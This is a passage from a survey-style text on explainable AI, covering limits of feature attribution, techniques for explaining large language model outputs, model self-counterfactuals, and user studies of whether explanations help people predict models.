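In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger negative result about a narrower group of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME's weights need not add up in this way, so the theorems don't apply to it.

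If income is the model's only feature, completeness makes A's SHAP value for income equal to A's score minus the average applicant's score. A positive value shows that A scores above average, but the score could rise, fall or stay flat as income increases from A's level.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. Given any attribution and any behaviour near the instance, they construct a model with both by adjusting its output further from the instance. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of predicting better than chance whether a higher income would raise the score. The proof assumes that the set of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the set of ordinary neural networks does, and that some reference inputs lie outside the instance's neighbourhood.

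This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to a feature and which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. LIME, run with random noise instead of bins, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

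Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but the theorems prove less than that. Other work does reach more general conclusions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common local explanations reveal nothing new about a model unless the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use such features differently. If retraining reverses the features' importance, a faithful ranking must change too.

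### Choosing by the question, or combining the answers

Iser argues that a "why" question nearly always implies a contrast, and that this contrast should guide the choice of explanation. If A wants to know what would have led to approval, a counterfactual fits. If an auditor wants to know which other applicants the same reason covers, the auditor needs a rule. LIME suits someone who wants to know which features affect the decision on average over a stated neighbourhood.

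This resolves the conflict between the three methods, but not the differences between results with four bins and results with eight. The neighbourhood, bins and distance are also part of the question, so a user has to choose them deliberately and report them. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution.

Once the question is precise, a user may not need an explanation method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. A can find out with one query whether an income of 50 would be enough. Broader questions take more queries. In their example, the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such a change over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

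Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) merge LIME, SHAP and Anchors explanations into one ranking in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*. They score each explanation for simplicity, faithfulness and stability, and give more influence to those that score better. An anchor has no weights, so they score each feature by the share of the data that the anchor's condition on that feature excludes. For A's anchor "income 40–50", income scores 0.875 and debt scores 0.

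In one version, a feature gets 1 point for first place and 1/4 for second. Combining A's anchor with LIME's four-bin weights, with equal influence, leaves two features tied at 1.25 points each. The tie doesn't show that income alone was enough for the refusal, and it no longer measures an average effect. Chatterjee and colleagues have a modest goal, mainly that the combined ranking should not score worst on any measure. Combining makes more sense for repeated runs of one method with the same settings, where averaging reduces random noise.

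*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Only the developer can do this, and two methods that agree can still make the same error.

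## Explaining the outputs of large language models

Comparing outputs across altered inputs is easy when the output is a class or a probability. A large language model that summarises a contract returns a paragraph instead, and almost any change to the prompt changes some of the wording. The prompt may contain thousands of words, so altering it word by word takes many queries. Many of these models are also available only through an interface that charges for each query.

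### Turning a response into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapt LIME and SHAP to generated text in a framework called MExGen. It keeps the original response as a reference and scores each altered prompt by how far it still leads to that response. If the model reveals the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), the score can be the average log probability of the original response y, which has ℓ tokens:

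S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppose a lender gives a language model applicant A's letter and asks for the main obstacle to a loan. The model answers "income too low", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three words. Removing the sentence that states A's income lowers these probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The score, which is the mean log probability of the three words, falls from −0.14 to −0.73, so that sentence mattered a great deal to the answer.

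Many paid interfaces return only text. The model must then write a new response to each altered prompt, and a second program measures how similar it is to the original response. The program can convert both responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compare the lists. It can also use BERTScore, which matches individual tokens of the two responses by meaning, or a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from the other.

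These scores measure different things. "The loan should be approved" and "the loan should not be approved" share most of their words, so a similarity score may rate them as similar even though they have opposite meanings. In tests on news summaries, BERTScore's ranking of the parts of the input was the closest to the ranking from log probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probabilities wherever the model provides them.

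### From sentences to words

MExGen saves queries by examining only the important sentences in detail. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into sentences, and set aside fixed parts such as the question.
2. Make ten altered copies per sentence, each with no more than two or three sentences removed.
3. Score the copies and fit a weighted sum, as LIME does.
4. Split the sentences with the largest weights into phrases of up to ten words, or into single words. Keep the other sentences whole.
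5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with this mixture of long and short parts.

With ten copies per part, an article of 400 words in 20 sentences takes 200 queries in the first round. If three sentences are then split into five phrases each, there are 32 parts, and the second round takes 320 queries. Treating every word as a separate part would take 4,000.

C-LIME's copies stay much closer to the original than those of ordinary LIME, which may remove so much of an article that too little is left to summarise. C-LIME also doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, because it gives the same total weight to the copies with one part missing as to those with two missing, and so on.

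A second version, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by removing each part alone or together with up to two others within two positions of it. This needs few queries, but it can't detect an interaction between a definition on a contract's first page and a clause on its last.

### How faithful the weights are

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the weights by removing the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the score fell. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens into clusters. They allowed PartitionSHAP as many queries as the more query-intensive of the two MExGen versions. Higher numbers are better, but the scales differ between rows.

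| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Removing one part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a passage, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

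C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but only slightly for Flan-UL2, the largest model, with 20 billion parameters. Removing one part at a time did worse than PartitionSHAP on that model, so splitting the text into sentences and phrases isn't enough by itself. The test could favour explanations that use the same score it does, but C-LIME with BERTScore could still outperform PartitionSHAP when the test used log probabilities.

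All three models are old and small by current standards. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) runs the L-SHAP version on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are newer but still small. It scores the sentences of a passage, then the words of the highest-scoring sentence.

### Cheaper models as stand-ins

Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's predictions with 1,000 altered copies each takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They propose running most of the queries on a cheaper model, on the grounds that language models often respond alike to similar inputs. Two checks guard against cases where the models differ:

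- Before using a stand-in for a task, they explain up to 50 inputs with both models. The stand-in passes if its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the direct ones, with 99% confidence. Fidelity here means how well the fitted surrogate predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered copies.
- For each new input, the two models must give the same answer. If they don't, the expensive model handles the queries after all.

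Liu and colleagues tested LIME and Kernel SHAP on 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They report keeping over 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations while saving 88%, but the saving varies by task and model. With LIME, the average saving for GPT-4o was 89% on sentiment, 82% on short written answers and 71% on multiple-choice exam questions. For the cheaper GPT-4o mini, it was only 45% on the exam questions.

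The explanations were also good enough to repair a prompt. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to a sentiment prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative weight in the explanation. Accuracy rose to 94.0% when the weights came from explaining the stand-in and 94.2% when they came from explaining GPT-4o itself, compared with 87.1% after random deletions.

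Long documents are harder to explain. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They then deleted the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 copies scored 0 on both collections, as did explanations made entirely with a stand-in, even with 10,000 copies. A 6,000-word contract has too many weights to estimate from so few copies. The stand-in is probably not the main problem, since LIME failed on the target models too.

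Focus-LIME uses the stand-in model only to find the relevant passages, narrowing from paragraphs to sentences. It then queries the model being explained on copies of the text that vary the words in those passages, keeping the rest unchanged. For GPT-4o on contracts, deleting the 10 highest-ranked words lowered the probability of the answer by 0.22 on average, and deleting the top 100 lowered it by 0.75. Using GPT-4o itself to find the passages gave almost the same results (0.21 and 0.76).

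Lawyers had marked the evidence for each answer in the contracts. Focus-LIME's list of top words contained 91% of the marked words when it was twice as long as the marked passage, and 65% when it was one and a half times as long. However, the method can't reveal the influence of a passage that the stand-in discarded, because the final copies never alter it.

### Rules about retrieved documents

Anchors can explain a language model that acts as a classifier, as Yu and colleagues showed with Llama 3 and Gemma 2. When the model writes free text, someone must first decide which responses count as the same. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) let the user choose any condition that a program or another language model can check, such as whether the response recommends an unsafe treatment.

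Their rules explain systems that retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Each rule is based on which documents are present or absent. In their example, a clinic's system retrieves three documents about long COVID and recommends calcium supplements, which don't work. The method finds a rule that whenever the second document is present, the system recommends an ineffective treatment, whichever of the others are there, so the clinic knows to check that document.

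A rule that certain documents guarantee a bad response allows no exceptions, unlike an anchor. Testing every combination of documents is feasible with three documents, which have only eight combinations. Ten documents have 1,024, but the search can skip many of these. For example, if the response is acceptable with documents 1 and 3 present, then neither document alone nor the pair can guarantee a bad response.

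The guarantee covers only these documents and this question, and it assumes that the same prompt always gets the same verdict. *RUBEN* (2026), which uses the same kind of rule, notes that random variation in the model or in the language model judging it can change the rules from one run to the next.

### Editing the prompt until the response changes

A counterfactual for generated text is a slightly different prompt that gets a meaningfully different response. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) searches for one by masking groups of one to three words and letting a smaller language model, T5, fill the gaps. It runs each edited prompt and scores how strongly the new response contradicts the original, or how much less helpful it is. The search continues from the most promising edits until the score passes a threshold. In one example, removing "right-wing" from a question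 about right-wing conservatism got a contradictory answer from Llama 3.1 8B.

The simpler of the two algorithms tries every remaining group of words before each edit. With 400 groups, it could need 400 + 399 + … + 1 = 80,200 queries. The other, CELL, has a fixed limit on queries. It tries many different edits at first, then uses more of its queries on variations of the best ones.

On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a contradictory response for 58% to 71% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and for 66% to 79% with the 70B version, depending on the size of the word groups. The edits typically amounted to a fifth to a third of the prompt's length. When Luss and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a suitable edit itself, its edits produced a contradiction in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL in the same test. The comparison favors CELL, which tried many edits on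 the model, while Llama wrote only one and could not test it.

Edits written by a language model can also miss changes that would occur together in reality. If an edited letter gives applicant A a better job but leaves the salary at 44, the model's response is little evidence of what a real promotion would do. *LIBERTy* (2026) finds that explanations based on such edits score well against human-written edits, which change texts in much the same way, but fail against counterfactuals computed from a known causal process.

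### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

The approach that needs the least computation is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) points out that this avoids computing gradients or solving an optimisation problem. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on small tables, where they could find the true nearest counterfactual.

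Mayne and colleagues built three tables with two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 rows, covering every combination of the chosen values. The models had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers described every row in words and recorded each model's prediction, which gave them its complete decision boundary. They then asked each model to change each row so that its prediction would flip, and looked up the prediction it had made for the changed row in a separate conversation.

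When the models weren't asked for a small change, their edits nearly always worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tables. Its edits went beyond the nearest counterfactual by 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two rows. To get a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table in 46% of cases.

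In the loan example, the lender would certainly approve A if A raised their income to 100 and paid off all debt. On the same kind of scale, that change is 0.50 from A's present position, while the nearest approval is 0.0375 away, so the change is about 0.46 larger than it needs to be. A would learn almost nothing about the lender's threshold from this advice.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would flip the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income table, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. o3 succeeded about 40% of the time, and its successful edits were within about 0.02 of the minimum. The table shows the percentage of all rows for which each model found an exact nearest counterfactual.

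| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

The wording of the request doesn't explain the failures, since Llama 3.3 did about equally badly with 20 versions of it. Unstable predictions don't explain them either, because 91% of Llama's failed edits on the income table still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Arithmetic isn't the main obstacle for the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four rows, and the two DeepSeek models did so at least 98% of the time.

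Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models don't predict their own behaviour. Thirty chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B contained no attempt to predict the model's own answers, and often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

On ordinary text, larger models more often make counterfactual edits that work. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models for minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts from a test of logical implication. With the basic request, 3% of the smallest Llama model's edits to the reviews worked, compared with 82% of the largest's. For Qwen, the success rates were 17% and 94%. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about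 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at one billion. The tasks also differ, because a model can flip a review by replacing "dull" with "engaging" without knowing where the boundary lies, but with a table it must locate a threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text was kept, which can't show whether a smaller edit would have worked.

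When the models were also asked to list the words responsible for a prediction and then change only those, their edits were usually smaller and closer to the words that people had highlighted, but didn't flip the prediction more reliably. An edit can therefore look more convincing without better explaining how the model made its prediction.

Neither study covers models released in 2026. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025, and the newest in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues date from 2024. With any model, a user can check whether a suggested edit works by running it in a new conversation, but finding out whether a smaller edit would also work requires searching through other possible edits.

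## Whether the explanations help people predict a model

A person can read a correct explanation and still not know what the model will do with the next input. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output. Someone who has read A's anchor, "income 40–50", should be able to predict that the lender will refuse an applicant who earns 45 and owes 30.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) adapted two tests of simulatability that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

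Explanations can affect people in other ways without helping them predict the model. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies, but more trust doesn't help if the model is bad. People may also prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it, or make better decisions just by copying an accurate model. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, a 2023 user study of counterfactuals, therefore measured people's accuracy separately from their confidence, satisfaction and trust.

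### Spotting a bad classifier with LIME

In their 2016 studies, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

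Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Because the students saw only a bad classifier, we don't know whether the explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one.

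A second study used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One classifier was trained on the original posts, the other on a version with many misleading words removed. The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on 1,638 web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared explanations of both classifiers' predictions and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Although they weren't machine-learning experts, they were good at picking the better one.

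The workers did better with LIME than with explanations made by removing words one at a time, and better when SP-LIME chose the examples. But every group saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the posts alone.

Other workers improved the worse classifier by choosing words from its explanations to delete. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of work in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. When SP-LIME chose the examples, they removed 200 words on average, and at least half the workers had selected 174 of those.

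These tasks suit LIME because a person only has to notice an irrelevant word or a patch of snow in the explanation. To predict the model's output, the person must also judge how much each feature matters and whether its weight applies to the new case.

### Predicting with anchors

In a 2018 study, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well 26 students could predict a model's output. All had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the census and rearrest data, the students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten random cases. The students also predicted a system's answers to questions about two photographs.

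The students were told to make a prediction only when very confident, and could otherwise answer "I don't know". In the table, precision is the percentage of their predictions that were correct, and perceived coverage is the percentage of cases for which they made a prediction.

| Data | Explanations seen | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
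| Census | one from LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Census | one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
| Census | two from LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Census | two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Rearrest | one from LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest | two from LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Rearrest | two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |
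| First photograph | none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| First photograph | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| First photograph | anchors | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Second photograph | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Second photograph | anchors | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster than students with LIME in every comparison, and their precision was at least 93% in all but one. The exception was the census data, where precision fell from 100% to 87.4% after the second anchor, slightly below the 89.9% with LIME. The students also made predictions for more cases after the second anchor, and may have applied the rules to some people whom neither rule covered. Precision was much less steady with LIME, where a second explanation raised it by 22 points on the census data and lowered it by 25 on the rearrest data.

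Precision favours a method whose users often decline to answer. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives the approximate share of all cases that the students predicted correctly, and this share is higher for LIME than for Anchors in all six comparisons. On the census data, the share is about 61% after one LIME explanation, 43% after one anchor and 44% with no explanation. The anchor helped by preventing wrong predictions, which the students made in about 36% of cases without an explanation and in none with one anchor.

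Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. Because the group was small and all the students were trained in machine learning, the results provide little evidence of how well a loan applicant would use the explanations.

### Testing five methods on equal terms

Hase and Bansal argue that earlier studies hadn't isolated the effect of the explanations, and they changed the test in four ways:

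- They didn't test people on the inputs they had explained. LIME displays the surrogate's predicted output, so an explanation of a test input can give away the answer. Three earlier studies had made this mistake.
- They first measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Their film-review model was 81% accurate, so on ordinary inputs a person who judged reviews well could predict about 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about how it works.
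- They required a prediction for every input, because an "I don't know" option favours explanations that cover few cases.

Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers in 39 tests. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and census records by income.

The study tested three other kinds of explanation besides LIME and Anchors. Its decision-boundary method shows a counterfactual and the steps leading to it. The prototype method shows the most similar known example, but it needs its own neural network, so it can't explain an existing black box. The composite method combines the other four.

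In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, the explanation of the original input stayed in view during the second round.

The table shows how much people's accuracy changed after they saw the explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test. Before the explanations, average accuracy was 62.7% on text, 70.7% on the census data, 69.7% in forward tests and 63.1% in counterfactual tests.

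| Method | Text | Table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

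Only the intervals for LIME on tabular data and prototypes in the counterfactual test exclude zero. Both results are tentative, because we would expect about one of the 20 intervals to exclude zero by chance. The other results don't show that the explanations were useless. The interval for Anchors on tabular data, for instance, runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 13.6.

One test item shows how an explanation can fail. The model had classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and people had to predict its output after several words were replaced, including "bittersweet" with "teary". The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME listed five words, all with weights below 0.04, and three of them had changed. The prediction became negative, which nothing in those weights suggested, and only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

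People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and the composite received the highest ratings, although the composite had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

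### Counterfactuals and the feeling of understanding

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE's counterfactuals with a nearest-neighbour program in place of a person. Experiments with people are less common. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any testing with users.

In their own experiment, 127 participants predicted the answers of an invented app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants made predictions for 40 people, with feedback after each one, then for 40 more without feedback.

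One group's feedback included a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group got a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the outcome.

| Feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
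| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the control group. They weren't clearly better than causal explanations at improving accuracy, but people found them considerably more satisfying and trustworthy. Comparing the two with a satisfaction survey would therefore have exaggerated their difference in accuracy.

Participants improved between the two rounds only on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which have two possible values each. They didn't improve on weight, drinking time or units of alcohol, whichever explanation they saw. Warren and colleagues suggest that features may be harder to learn when they have more possible values. This matters for loans because a counterfactual about income gives one value that would change the decision, and the person has to work out how the model treats other incomes.

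Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the recommended dose with an alternative reported a better understanding of the app than the control group, but were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues compare these results to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the causes of familiar things.

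*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably raising their confidence.

A counterfactual could cover more cases if it gave ranges. Applicant A might learn that any income from 50 to 100 would be enough with a debt of up to 20. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such interval counterfactuals on 236 people who estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Other groups received ordinary counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation.

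No group predicted the model's output significantly better than any other. The interval group estimated the true prices better than the control group when they could see the model's prediction. When they had all the information about the house, they also chose the model's estimate over their own more often. Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as better understanding of the model, but people could have achieved them by staying closer to its predictions. Relying on the model helped here because people tended to make larger errors on their own.

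*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an income-prediction experiment in which feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance on incorrect predictions.

### How accurate an explanation must be

Most studies with people can't separate the quality of an explanation from the difficulty of reading it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the quality directly. They drew random-looking curves and hid either a peak or a valley in each, and a simulated AI classified each curve by which of the two it contained. The explanation highlighted a stretch of the curve that covered the peak or valley exactly for some participants and partly missed it for others.

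The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap with the true location | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, many participants performed close to chance, while others did very well. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used.

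Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This is worrying for methods such as LIME, because readers can't see how faithful a real explanation is and may feel they understand the model even when the explanation is unfaithful.

### Why the studies disagree

Rules helped people more than weights in the Anchors study, while Hase and Bansal found the clearest gain with weights. Some of this difference comes from letting people decline to answer. The choice of examples may also matter. Hase and Bansal gave every method the same examples, and note that LIME and Anchors might have done better in the forward test with examples chosen to cover many inputs.

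Whether people can see the explanation while predicting also makes a difference. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a decision tree with a list of weights in a study of 340 people. People with the tree predicted 78.7% of a mushroom classifier's outputs correctly when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it. For people with weights, being able to see them made no significant difference. Both the tree and the weights explained a whole model instead of one prediction, so the results apply to LIME and Anchors only indirectly.

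The better format also depended on the data. With the explanation in view, people did better with the tree than with the weights on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), where the relationships were less linear. On wine quality, people working from memory did better with the weights (72.3% against 63.9%). When people had to change one feature of a wine to flip the prediction, the success rates were only 43.6% with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. These participants had understood the format, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check.

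Explanations also help little with decisions that people can already make well. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people classified texts with an AI's help. Explanations reliably helped them detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge sentiment, which they could already do well.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification decisions. People did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no help, but explanations added only a small gain over the predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but the analysis grouped anchors with counterfactuals, so it can't compare the two.

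Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator can work out the answer from the input alone, its accuracy doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.
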